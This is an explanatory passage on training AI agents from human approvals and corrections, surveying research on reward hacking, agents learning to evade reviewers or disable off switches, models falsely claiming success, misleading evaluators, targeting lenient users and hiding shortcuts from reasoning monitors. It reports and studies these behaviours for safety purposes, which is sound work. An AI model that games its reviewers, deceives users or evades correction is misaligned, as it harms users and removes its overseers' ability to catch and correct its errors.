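Approvals and denials come disproportionately from new users. If new and experienced users started equal numbers of sessions, new users would account for 57% of the sessions with manual approval. Experienced users more often react by interrupting, and interruptions are harder to interpret. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions that Claude classified, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user had received enough help to continue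 alone. Treating every interruption as a denial would therefore mislabel many of them.

The log may also contain less review of difficult work. On Anthropic's public API, 87% of tool calls in the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% in highly complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

Weighting by experience would correct the balance between the two groups, but it wouldn't account for how each person chooses which sessions to review. Someone might approve each command manually on a company's payment system but let the agent run automatically on a weekend project, so the manual and automatic sessions would differ even for the same user. A product could ask for approval of a few randomly chosen actions in automatic sessions, though users who turned off the prompts to avoid interruptions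 might object.

### Comparing sessions that a filter flagged

Users also decide whether a company may study or train on their sessions. Anthropic's comparison of manual and automatic approval in Claude Code, from May and June 2026, used only sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model then graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic review.

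Anthropic concludes that automatic review leads to fewer harmful actions, but its percentages show only that serious unrequested harm was more common among flagged manual sessions than among flagged automatic ones. Comparing all sessions also requires knowing how often the pipeline flagged each kind, which the article does not report. If the pipeline flagged 1 in 1,000 manual sessions and 3 in 1,000 automatic ones, there would be 63 flagged sessions with serious harm per million manual sessions and 72 per million automatic ones. The ranking reverses whenever automatic sessions are more than 2.6 times as likely to be flagged as manual ones.

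These flagging rates are invented, and the true ones may be nearly equal, but there are reasons to expect a difference. Automatic review lets the agent work for longer without stopping, so a session may give the pipeline more to flag. Users at that time also had to opt in to automatic review, and they may have done so for different kinds of work. The gap held at every level of severity that Anthropic tested, so it is unlikely to be an artifact of the grading scale, but this test does not account for how sessions entered the sample.

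Anthropic's experiment with paid testers is better evidence that automatic review blocks more dangerous commands, because no filter determined which cases were counted. To learn how often harm occurs in real use, Anthropic would also need to grade a random sample of unflagged sessions from each mode and report the flagging rates.

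## How the training algorithm treats an overridden action

When a reviewer changes the lamp refund from 500 dollars to 50 and the case ends well, the good result comes from an action the agent did not propose. A developer who trains the agent on results has to decide which action gets the credit. Crediting the 500-dollar proposal rewards a mistake, while crediting the 50-dollar refund rewards the right action but doesn't penalize the wrong one.

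In this section, an override is any decision that replaces the agent's action, including a denial, which replaces it with doing nothing. The choice of how to treat an overridden action arises in reinforcement learning because the reward arrives after the reviewer has stepped in. SFT and DPO on edits avoid this choice because their losses do not include the result of the case.

### What the reward pays for

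Suppose the shop gives 10 points when the customer receives the right refund, 4 points for a refund of 190 dollars and −10 points for one of 500. The agent loses 1 point for checking the itemised order, because checking takes time. An agent that skips the check might propose 500 dollars, which a reviewer cuts to 50. It might instead propose 190 dollars, which goes out unreviewed because it is below the shop's 200-dollar threshold. The table credits all points to the agent's own behaviour.

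| Agent's behaviour | Amount paid | No charge for overrides | 3-point charge per override | Same charge, 10 points for any case without a complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks the order, proposes 50 dollars | 50 dollars | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Skips the check, proposes 500 dollars | 50 dollars | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| Skips the check, proposes 190 dollars | 190 dollars | 4 | 4 | 10 |

Without a penalty for overrides, the agent gets the most reward by skipping the check and relying on the reviewer. A 3-point penalty makes checking the order the best choice, but only if the shop notices overpayments. If the shop scores cases by complaints, the agent gets the most reward by overpaying just below the threshold, since a customer who gets 140 dollars too much is unlikely to complain.

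If reviewers catch a share $c$ of the 500-dollar proposals, skipping the check earns $10c - 10(1-c)$ points on average. Relying on reviewers is worthwhile only when this average is more than 9, which requires $c$ to be above 95%.

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, measured this kind of reliance on a simulated drone flying a figure of eight. Software corrected unsafe commands before the drone carried them out, but the learning algorithm recorded the agent's original commands. Larger corrections incurred larger penalties. The table gives the average score out of 250 with the software on and off.

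| Training | Software on | Software off |
|---|---|---|
| Without corrections | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| With corrections, penalty weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| With corrections, penalty weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| With corrections, penalty weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |

With a small penalty, the agent flew the drone well only while the software was correcting it. With the largest penalty, the average score was the same with or without the software, but the drone still broke some safety limits without it.

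Relying on a corrector does no harm if the corrector is always there, which is how Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues intend their software to be used. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) makes the same assumption and proves that an agent can then learn its task without taking the filter into account and lose nothing in final performance. But at the larger shop, 9,500 of 10,000 refunds go out without review, so an agent that relies on reviewers would usually have nobody to correct it.

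### A model of overridden actions

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, studied how different algorithms respond to overrides. In the standard model of reinforcement learning, the agent is in a situation $x$, its policy chooses action $a$ with probability $\pi(a \mid x)$, and that action takes effect. Their model, the modified-action Markov decision process, adds a function

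$$P_A(a \mid \pi, x),$$

which is the probability that $a$ is the action carried out in situation $x$ when the agent has policy $\pi$. Without a reviewer, this equals $\pi(a \mid x)$. If a reviewer always changes the 500-dollar lamp refund (probability 0.30) to the 50-dollar one (0.10), $P_A$ is 0.40 for the 50-dollar refund and zero for the 500-dollar one.

The function depends on the whole policy, not only on the proposed action, so it can also describe a supervisor who tests the agent in a simulator before deciding whether to let it act.

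When nobody overrides the agent, several standard training objectives lead to the same best policy. Langlois and Everitt proved that overrides make them diverge.

**Direct reward maximization** searches for the policy that collects the most reward, whatever happens between its choice of action and the reward. Evolution strategies do this by trying random variations of a policy and moving towards those that score well. Since overrides change the score, the best policy takes them into account.

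**Q-learning** keeps an estimate $Q(x,a)$ of the total reward from carrying out action $a$ in situation $x$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step, it moves the estimate towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(x', a'),$$

where $r$ is the reward, $x'$ is the next situation and $\gamma$ discounts future rewards. The maximum covers every possible next action, including those a reviewer would block. $P_A$ does not appear in the formula, so the solution is the best policy for a world without overrides.

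**Sarsa** replaces the maximum with the value of one next action, $Q(x', a')$, and the result depends on which action that is. In "virtual" Sarsa, $a'$ is the action the policy would choose, and the solution ignores overrides, as Q-learning's does. In "empirical" Sarsa, $a'$ is the action carried out. The agent then accounts for overrides at later steps, but not for a possible override of its current action.

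Suppose a badly designed reward gives 10 points for a 500-dollar refund and 6 for a 50-dollar one. The agent first chooses between the ordinary refund tool, where a reviewer changes 500 dollars to 50, and a goodwill-payment tool, which nobody reviews but whose use deducts 1 point. Ignoring discounting, and assuming the agent has learned the reward for each payment, Q-learning and virtual Sarsa value the ordinary tool at 10 and the goodwill tool at 9. An agent trained with either algorithm therefore picks the ordinary tool and proposes 500 dollars, and the reviewer corrects it every time. Empirical Sarsa values the ordinary tool at only 6, because that tool ends up paying 50 dollars, so its agent switches to the goodwill tool. An agent trained by direct reward maximization also switches, unless it finds a way to word the 500-dollar proposal so that the reviewer lets it through.

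### Two ways to avoid correction

Langlois and Everitt distinguish two incentives that overrides can create. An adversarial state incentive is an incentive to steer towards situations with less correction, for example by using the goodwill tool or disabling an off switch. An adversarial policy incentive is an incentive to shape the proposal, or the policy itself, so that it does not trigger a correction, for example by proposing 190 dollars to stay under the threshold. Direct reward maximization creates both incentives, empirical Sarsa creates only the first, and Q-learning and virtual Sarsa create neither. "Adversarial" describes the behaviour that earns reward and does not imply that the agent is hostile to its reviewers.

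The researchers tested this in a small artificial environment. The agent chooses to do a task in a simulation or for real, but 10% of the time it ends up in the other one. Completing the task honestly earns 0 points in the simulation and 2 for real, while exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 in the simulation and 3 for real. When the agent is doing the real task, a supervisor checks whether its policy would exploit the flaw in the simulation. If so, the supervisor aborts the task and the agent loses 3 points. The expected rewards below follow from these rules.

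| Algorithm | Chooses | In the simulation | For real | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Real task | Exploits | Tries to exploit, supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, supervisor aborts | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Real task | Completes honestly | Exploits | 2.7 |

Each algorithm reached the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. Empirical Sarsa mostly avoided the supervised task. The evolution strategy learned to behave honestly only where the supervisor was checking. This earned more than the 1.8 points available for choosing the real task and being honest throughout. The evolution strategy also needed far more training data than the other algorithms.

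Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and virtual Sarsa arguably the best of these options, despite their low reward, because the agent's attempts to exploit the flaw remain visible. A supervisor who keeps blocking the same action can see that something is wrong with the reward.

### Interruptions and off switches

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) had already studied the case where a person temporarily takes control. It describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes indoors and 1 point for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and a person then shuts the robot down and brings it inside. Outdoor work therefore earns about 0.5 points on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owners would rather it carried boxes in.

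Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if interruptions during training do not stop it from approaching the policy that would be best with no further interruptions. They proved that Q-learning has this property and that ordinary Sarsa, which uses the action carried out in its update, does not. In their counterexample, Sarsa settles on a route that earns 0.9 points per step because the route that earns 1 point per step passes through a place where interruptions occur. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its update replaces the forced action with one drawn from the agent's own policy.

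The proof requires some chance that the agent will not be interrupted while it is learning, though that chance can shrink towards zero. If it were always interrupted, the agent might never find out where the blocked action leads.

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, tested two algorithms that use neural networks. The agent had to cross a corridor where it had a 50% chance of being stopped for the rest of the episode, but it could first take a detour to a button that disabled the interruption. A2C, a policy-gradient method, learned to press the button, while Rainbow, which builds on Q-learning, did not. However, the researchers first had to change Rainbow's software so that it learned from the action carried out instead of the one the agent had proposed.

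Langlois and Everitt found the same split in their version of this test. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa did not press the button, while empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy did. In a second test, drinking whisky earned a small reward but made most of the agent's later moves random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa drank it because they ignored its effect on their later actions, while the other two avoided it. An agent that ignores changes to its actions is therefore easier to correct, but it also fails to avoid damage to its control over those actions.

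### Which action to record

The same algorithm can ignore overrides or adapt to them, depending on what the log records. Langlois and Everitt note that if Q-learning records the proposed action and treats the override as part of the environment's response, it learns to account for overrides. This works when the override depends on the proposed action and the situation, but not when it depends on the rest of the policy.

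Recording only the action carried out can prevent the agent from discovering a mistake. Suppose its initial estimates are 12 points for a 500-dollar refund and 9 for a 50-dollar one. Each override records another 50-dollar refund that earned 10 points, so that estimate settles at 10. The estimate for 500 dollars stays at 12 even after hundreds of overrides, because nobody ever pays that refund, and the agent keeps proposing it. If a reviewer misses one, the result is −10 points. In the version of Q-learning that Langlois and Everitt analyse, the first result replaces the initial estimate entirely, so a single missed error would lower the estimate for 500 dollars to −10, well below the estimate for 50 dollars.

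Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared four ways of recording overrides on a simulated drone, averaging the results over five algorithms. The record could contain:

- the proposed action, with the reward that followed the override
- the proposed action, with that reward minus a penalty
- the action carried out, with its reward
- both the penalised proposal and the action carried out.

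Recording the proposed action with a penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest overrides. Recording the action carried out instead, or recording both, reduced performance when the software replaced unsafe commands with random safe ones, but seemed to help when it chose the nearest safe command. A reviewer's edit is more like the nearest safe command because it is a modified version of the proposal.

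The penalty worked for the drone, but it may not work with human reviewers. The drone's software blocked every unsafe command, so the agent could avoid the penalty only by choosing safe ones. With human reviewers, the agent can also avoid the penalty by making errors they don't notice.

Longer tasks also require a way to credit the steps before an override. Suppose an agent handling a refund opens the wrong order at step 3, the reviewer fixes the case at step 6, and the agent writes a polite message at step 7. Rewarding the whole episode would also reward opening the wrong order. *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs from Sparse Episode Outcomes* (Fang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) divides robot episodes according to who was in control. Only the robot's steps after the last human intervention get credit or blame for the final outcome, and the human's actions serve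 as examples to imitate. In the refund example, only the agent's message would get credit for the outcome.

The full method raised success on three two-armed tasks from 36% to 92%, 44% to 88%, and 12% to 38%, but no experiment isolated the effect of dividing the credit. The rule also does not penalize the mistake at step 3. RLIF's negative reward just before an intervention could do so, but it could also give the agent an incentive to avoid interventions.

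### What this implies for language models

Reinforcement learning for language models usually uses policy gradients, which these theorems do not cover. Orseau and Armstrong do not settle whether these methods can easily be made safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt report that REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, behaves differently from the other algorithms they analysed, and they leave a precise account to future work. The conclusions below about language models are therefore inferences from the form of the policy-gradient update, not published results.

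REINFORCE moves the policy in the direction $R\,\nabla\log\pi(y \mid x)$, where $R$ is the reward and $y$ is an output drawn from the policy. Suppose the log credits the proposal $y$, and let $\bar R(x,y)$ be the average reward after the reviewer has responded to it. The average update is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\bar R(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y \mid x)\big] = \nabla \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\bar R(x,y).$$

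The right-hand side is the gradient of the expected reward with the reviewer included. Policy-gradient training on credited proposals should therefore act like direct reward maximization and create both adversarial incentives. A2C's use of the off-switch button is consistent with this inference.

In the refund table, suppose the agent checks the order half the time and otherwise skips the check and proposes 500 dollars. Its average reward without a charge is then 9.5. Developers commonly subtract this average from each reward before updating, which gives skipping the check +0.5 and checking −0.5, so training makes the agent rely more on the reviewer. With the 3-point charge and complaint-based scoring, the same update favours proposing 190 dollars once the agent has tried it. Logging the original proposal is also the likely default, because the software normally trains a model on the tokens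 it generated, which include that proposal.

The equation assumes that the reviewer responds to each proposal separately. If reviewers relax after a good month, $\bar R$ also changes with the policy, and the update omits that effect. Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE in an extreme case, where the environment favoured whichever actions the policy made unlikely. REINFORCE ended with an average reward of −0.54, compared with 0.55 for the evolution strategy, which measures the effect of the whole policy.

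If the log pairs the reward with the edited refund $y'$ instead, the update is $R\,\nabla\log\pi(y' \mid x)$. With a positive reward, this is reward-weighted SFT on the edit, so the 500-dollar proposal loses probability only indirectly.

A developer could correct for the reviewer having produced some of these actions by multiplying each update by $\pi(y' \mid x)/P_A(y' \mid \pi, x)$. For the 50-dollar refund, this factor is 0.10/0.40, or 0.25. On average, the updates then match those in a world without a reviewer, except that they omit actions the reviewer always blocks. The omitted 500-dollar refund, with a probability of 0.30 and a reward of −10, would have contributed a term three times as large as the 50-dollar refund's. Q-learning has the same gap.

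Recording both the agent's proposed action and the reviewer's replacement, with a penalty on the proposal, closes that gap. This works much like an edit pair, but the penalty still gives the agent an incentive to avoid review.

### Where the theorems stop

Langlois and Everitt's convergence theorems apply to algorithms that store a separate estimate for every action in every situation and try each combination infinitely often. Training took ten million steps even in their environment with three decision points. The shop has 10,000 refunds a month, and hardly any two customer messages are identical. A language model has to generalise between them, so an override in one case can change its behaviour in others in ways the theorems do not describe. For empirical Sarsa, a stable solution may not even exist.

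The theorems also assume that the agent's description of a situation contains everything that affects the result, but reviewers often know things that the description leaves out. Suppose that half the orders the agent has not checked need a refund of $50 and the other half need $120, and that the reviewer always enters the right amount. In a log of the actions carried out, a $50 refund earns 10 points every time, because the reviewer chose it only when it was right. An agent trained on that log could learn to skip the check and always propose $50, which would be wrong half the time.

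An agent that ignores overrides may not be what the shop wants either. It has no incentive to evade its reviewers, but it may keep proposing 500 dollars for every broken lamp, so the reviewers' workload would never fall and each proposal they missed would cost the shop 450 dollars. The shop could instead leave overridden steps out of the outcome reward and train separately on pairs of proposed and corrected actions. The agent would then learn that 50 dollars was better than 500 without getting credit for the reviewer's fix or being penalized for having been reviewed.

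## Learning to propose whatever passes review

Training on review decisions rewards proposals that pass, so reviewers will probably approve a larger share of the agent's proposals over time. The pass rate can rise because the agent proposes better refunds or because its mistakes become harder to spot, so the shop may wrongly take a rising rate as proof that its refunds are improving.

Let $g$ be the share of proposals that are good, $a$ the share of good proposals that pass, and $b$ the share of bad proposals that pass. The pass rate is

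$$P(\text{pass}) = g\,a + (1-g)\,b.$$

Suppose 80% of proposals are good, 95% of the good ones pass and 30% of the bad ones pass. The pass rate is 76% + 6%, or 82%. If bad proposals start to pass 80% of the time, the pass rate rises to 92%, even though the agent's proposals are no better. The agent could also reach 92% by making far fewer bad proposals.

| Situation | Good proposals | Good ones that pass | Bad ones that pass | Pass rate | Bad share of what passes |
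|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 95% | 30% | 82% | 7.3% |
| The agent makes fewer mistakes | 95.4% | 95% | 30% | 92% | 1.5% |
| Reviewers miss more mistakes | 80% | 95% | 80% | 92% | 17.4% |

If reviewers approved every mistake, an agent that got 20% of its refunds wrong would have a higher pass rate (96%) than an agent that made no mistakes (95%).

Getting a refund right raises the agent's expected reward by $a-b$, the difference between a good proposal's chance of passing review and a bad one's. This difference is 65 percentage points at the start and 15 when reviewers miss most mistakes. If the agent loses more reward than this by checking the order, training favours skipping the check.

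An agent can also raise its pass rate by avoiding hard cases. If it handed a person exactly the 20% of cases it would have got wrong, 95% of its remaining proposals would pass. The rate would still be 95% if it also handed over half of the cases it would have got right, so a pass rate means little without a count of the cases the agent completed.

### Cursor trains an agent on its users' reactions

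Cursor, whose Tab model learns from accepted suggestions, also trains its coding agent, Composer, on how people react to it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) explains that the method uses real sessions because a simulator can reproduce a programmer's computer much more accurately than the programmer's behavior.

The editor records what users do after Composer responds, and Cursor turns these records into rewards. Each round of training uses billions of tokens from sessions with the current version. Cursor updates the model, checks the new version for serious regressions on its benchmarks, and releases it. A round takes about five hours, so nearly all the training data comes from the version that Cursor is updating.

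Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different users. With the new training, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and responses arrived 10.3% faster. The article gives no margins of error.

Composer also learned two ways to avoid negative rewards. The first involved tool calls, such as reading a file or running a command. Cursor originally discarded training examples that contained an invalid call. Composer began making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided the negative reward.

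Discarding examples of broken calls can lead policy-gradient training to make those calls more likely. When valid attempts at a hard task fail, training makes such attempts less likely, and some of the probability they lose can go to broken calls. If those calls are discarded, training never makes them less likely. Cursor fixed the problem by including broken calls as negative examples.

A shop can create the same loophole by excluding timed-out proposals when it cleans its log. This keeps the agent from being penalised because a reviewer was away. But if long, confusing proposals time out more often, it also gives the agent an incentive to write them. The shop should watch whether the share of excluded records grows, especially among hard cases.

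Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking for clarification, because part of its reward came from the edits it made and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward meant that the incentive to ask never reversed. Cursor noticed and changed the reward, which stabilised editing rates that would otherwise have fallen steeply.

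### Faults that users cannot see

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes cheating easier to catch. A model that cheats in a simulator gets a higher score, but real users want their work done, so each attempt to cheat "essentially becomes a bug report". They add that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition.

That argument works for faults that users notice before the reward is calculated. Composer currently gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, while a security flaw may go unnoticed for months. For example, if Composer stopped running a slow check, its faster answers might prevent three complaints in every 100 sessions, while ten more faults got through. If users noticed only one of those faults within the hour, there would be two fewer complaints overall, and the reward would rise despite the extra faults.

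Cursor's results can't rule this out, because they measure speed and users' reactions. An edit with a hidden flaw stays in the codebase and draws no complaint. In the SWE-chat sessions, the group that introduced likely security flaws more often also had a higher survival rate for agent-written code. Even though users could see the excessive questions, Cursor noticed them through its monitoring, and the article mentions no complaints about them.

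Benchmarks are a better safeguard here because they do not depend on a user's reaction. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes CursorBench, which uses tasks from the coding sessions of Cursor's engineers and measures code quality as well. But a test for sudden regressions can miss a slow decline. At one release every five hours, a model that lost 0.1 points each time would lose more than 3 points in a week. Comparing each version with a fixed older one, as well as with its predecessor, would reveal the decline.

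Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested a case in which users could not see the model's fault. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. After each round of KTO, the updated model held new conversations and collected new ratings.

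In one task, the model tries to book a ticket and the booking tool returns an error. The user sees the model's messages but not the tool's reply, and tends to give a bad rating if the model mentions the error. The model learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded, try to talk them out of the trip, or keep asking for details as if nothing had failed. A real traveller would eventually discover that there was no ticket, but the good rating would already be in the training data.

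The model could also learn to misbehave only with the people who rewarded it. In another task, simulated users discussed problems such as substance abuse, and some gave good ratings when the model encouraged harmful behaviour. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to encourage them while giving the rest appropriate advice. An average over all conversations would barely change.

Williams and colleagues note that this kind of targeting is harder with paid annotators, because a model usually has no information about them. But a refund agent's context might include the name of the reviewer on duty, and the agent could then learn to be careful with strict reviewers and careless with lenient ones. The reviewer's identity needs to be in the log, but not in the agent's context.

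Neither fix the researchers tried was reliable. When they used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, some harmful behaviour decreased. In the booking task, the model stopped falsely claiming success but began manipulating users in a less obvious way. Adding standard safety data, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harm. It also improved scores on tests for flattery and toxicity, which made the model look safer than it was.

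The users in this study were language models, and their reactions depended partly on the researchers' prompts, so the results do not show how often real users would reward such behaviour. A few rounds of training were still enough to teach the behaviour when the ratings favoured it. The researchers found the same pattern in larger models, up to 27 billion parameters.

### When approval rises and accuracy does not

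In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had real people judge the outputs of two models with 7 billion parameters each. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. The researchers trained both with reinforcement learning, using a reward meant to imitate human judgement.

The researchers tried two rewards for the question-answering model. One came from a task-specific reward model trained on people's verdicts on similar answers, and the other from a general reward model trained on data from ChatbotArena, where users compare chatbots' responses. For programs, people in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests before deciding whether the code was right, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for the problem.

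The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with Python experience, who had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. They earned more for correct verdicts and did not know which version of the model they were judging.

| Training | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs that people accepted before training | Wrong outputs that people accepted after training |
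|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs barely changed. The last two columns measure $b$, using only problems the model got wrong both before and after training. If the shop's reviewers started accepting 48% of bad refunds instead of 30%, its pass rate would rise from 82% to about 86% even if the refunds didn't improve.

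The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds against 540, and wrote slightly more tests, so a lack of effort does not explain the result. After training, the wrong programs were harder to read and more often passed the students' tests. Wrong answers to the reading questions also came with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence.

The researchers also trained models on actual correctness. Accuracy rose, and the models' remaining errors misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself.

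The study's models were small by today's standards, its evaluators had limited time, and only ten of them checked programs. A refund is usually easier to check than an algorithm, but refund reviewers may decide in seconds rather than minutes. The study's evaluators could also earn a bonus, an incentive that refund reviewers may not have.

### Following the grader

An agent that has learned what reviewers like behaves the same as one that has learned what the shop wants, as long as reviewers like what the shop wants. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell the two apart. They studied checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different points in its training) from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training.

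The researchers fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described an automatic grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that insists on honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. None of the documents described how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

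Each copy then received a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could complete the task by breaking that promise. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For the early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78 during training. A second task, which gave the model an incentive to falsify a report, produced the same pattern.

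The team also ran a broader test with harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Over four checkpoints and 14 sets of coding tasks, the models increasingly sided with the grader on average, while their choices in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed much less. The increase was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others.

The researchers checked the method on models they had trained to please one known party. It usually identified the right party, but it failed on three of four evaluations for the model meant to please users, which they attribute to weak training of that model. The invented documents might also favour one side in ways nobody noticed. The o3 checkpoints are not the model that OpenAI released.

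For a company that trains on reviewers' corrections, the finding matters most for actions nobody reviews. An agent that has learned to follow the reviewer can handle the 9,500 refunds that go out unseen only with habits carried over from the reviewed ones. Tests of its behaviour also become less informative. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model which does whatever it expects a grader to reward may score well on alignment tests for that reason alone. Training against the faults that such tests uncover may teach it only what graders check.

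### Punishing the explanation instead of the action

Reviewers usually read the agent's explanation with its proposal, so a denial can change how the agent explains itself without changing what it does. Google saw a similar effect when a penalty for shortcuts also applied to a model's written reasoning. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses this effect in a small training run that was not part of any production model.

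According to figures quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), language about cheating became 61% rarer in the model's reasoning over the run, but features of its solutions that suggest cheating became 26% more common. The share of its shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, unmentioned ones became about four times as common ($1.26 \times 36.4 / 11.2 \approx 4.1$).

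In a comparable run where the penalty did not take the model's reasoning into account, the model mentioned shortcuts at about the same rate throughout. This supports Google's explanation, although the comparison uses two existing runs rather than a planned experiment.

A refund reviewer can create the same pressure without meaning to. Suppose the agent proposes refunding 500 dollars for the lamp order and adds, "I have not opened the itemised order." Reviewers will deny most such proposals, as they should. If they deny far fewer proposals without that sentence, the easiest way for the agent to avoid a denial is to stop writing it. Training on an edit pair in which the reviewer deletes the admission but keeps the amount directly teaches the agent to leave the admission out.

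The shop can remove this incentive by showing reviewers an automatic list of the records the agent opened. The agent then gains nothing by leaving out the admission. If the shop wants to penalize the agent, it should penalize the missing check and exclude the admission from the training loss.

### Giving reviewers better evidence

A reviewer with better evidence catches more bad proposals, which lowers $b$ and raises the reward for being right. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, volunteers who saw a bare prompt approved harmless actions more often than unsafe ones, by 36.7 percentage points. When the screen was organised around consequences, the difference was 61.6 points. An agent trained on the second group's decisions would gain much more by proposing safe actions.

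But nobody had trained an agent on those volunteers' approvals. Wen and colleagues show that the errors that remain after such training can be harder to catch, even for people who try hard to find them. Extra evidence helps reviewers most when the agent didn't write it. A reviewer who compares the refund with the price list and the customer's photograph does not have to rely on the agent's summary of either.

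The shop would also have to remeasure $b$ after each round of training. It can again plant errors in the queue, but it should base them on the agent's recent mistakes, because reviewers may still catch last year's errors easily while missing the kind the agent now makes.

### Rewards from later outcomes

The shop could base the reward on how the refund turns out rather than on whether it was approved. In the booking task, a rating given after the travel date would have penalized the false claim of success. Wen and colleagues' result with true correctness also supports this approach, but they had thorough tests for every program. The shop has complaints, which rarely reveal overpayments, so it would also need returned goods or warehouse records.

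Waiting for outcomes makes the training data older. If the shop released a new agent every five hours, as Cursor can, the reward for a refund with a 30-day outcome would arrive 144 versions later. Jackson and colleagues say that training on an older version's behaviour is harder and more likely to strengthen a habit past the point where it helps. Slow outcomes therefore suit an agent that changes every few months better than one that changes several times a day.

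Outcome rewards also fail if the agent can influence the measurement. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Flash write tests for a programming problem and then a program that had to pass them. The model earned a reward for valid, correct tests and another when its program passed. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write correct tests that were far too easy. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. A refund agent could do the same if it wrote the damage report that the shop later used to judge the refund.

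### Approval of single steps

The model wrote easy tests because ordinary reinforcement learning gives each action credit for the rewards that come after it. In situation $x_t$, training favours the action $a_t$ with the highest expected value of

$$r(x_t,a_t) + \sum_{k \ge 1}\gamma^{k}\, r(x_{t+k},a_{t+k}).$$

An easy test earns little by itself, but it makes the next reward easy to get. Farquhar and colleagues remove the sum and train each action on

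$$r^I(x_t,a_t) + r^A(x_t,a_t),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action helps with the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what happens next. The method's full name is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The agent can still learn a long plan, provided the overseer can see the point of each step.

With exactly the same rewards for the two steps, MONA produced a model that wrote better programs in the programming task but earned less measured reward. In a second task, the model had to rewrite loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decide on them from the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, but in the data nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

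The model's decisions still depended on nationality after ordinary training but not after MONA, and the MONA model did about as well as it could without that information. The monitor found almost nothing to penalise in either model, so its reports could not be used to distinguish them. The third test was a simple grid world in which the agent could tamper with the camera that monitored it. Tampering became more likely as training optimised for rewards further in the future.

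MONA's protection depends on where the approval comes from. In the loan task, the researchers also tried having a frozen model make the final decision and using the result as approval for the first step. Nationality then influenced the decisions again. Approval has to reflect whether a step looks sensible to the overseer, and the step should not earn credit for the outcome it led to.

The shop can still use later outcomes if each outcome rewards only the final refund and reviewers judge the earlier steps separately. SFT, DPO and KTO already work this way when the log stores each proposal as a separate record. RLIF doesn't, because it passes the penalty for an intervention back to earlier steps. Under MONA, the agent learns about an early mistake, such as opening the wrong order, only if a reviewer marks that step.

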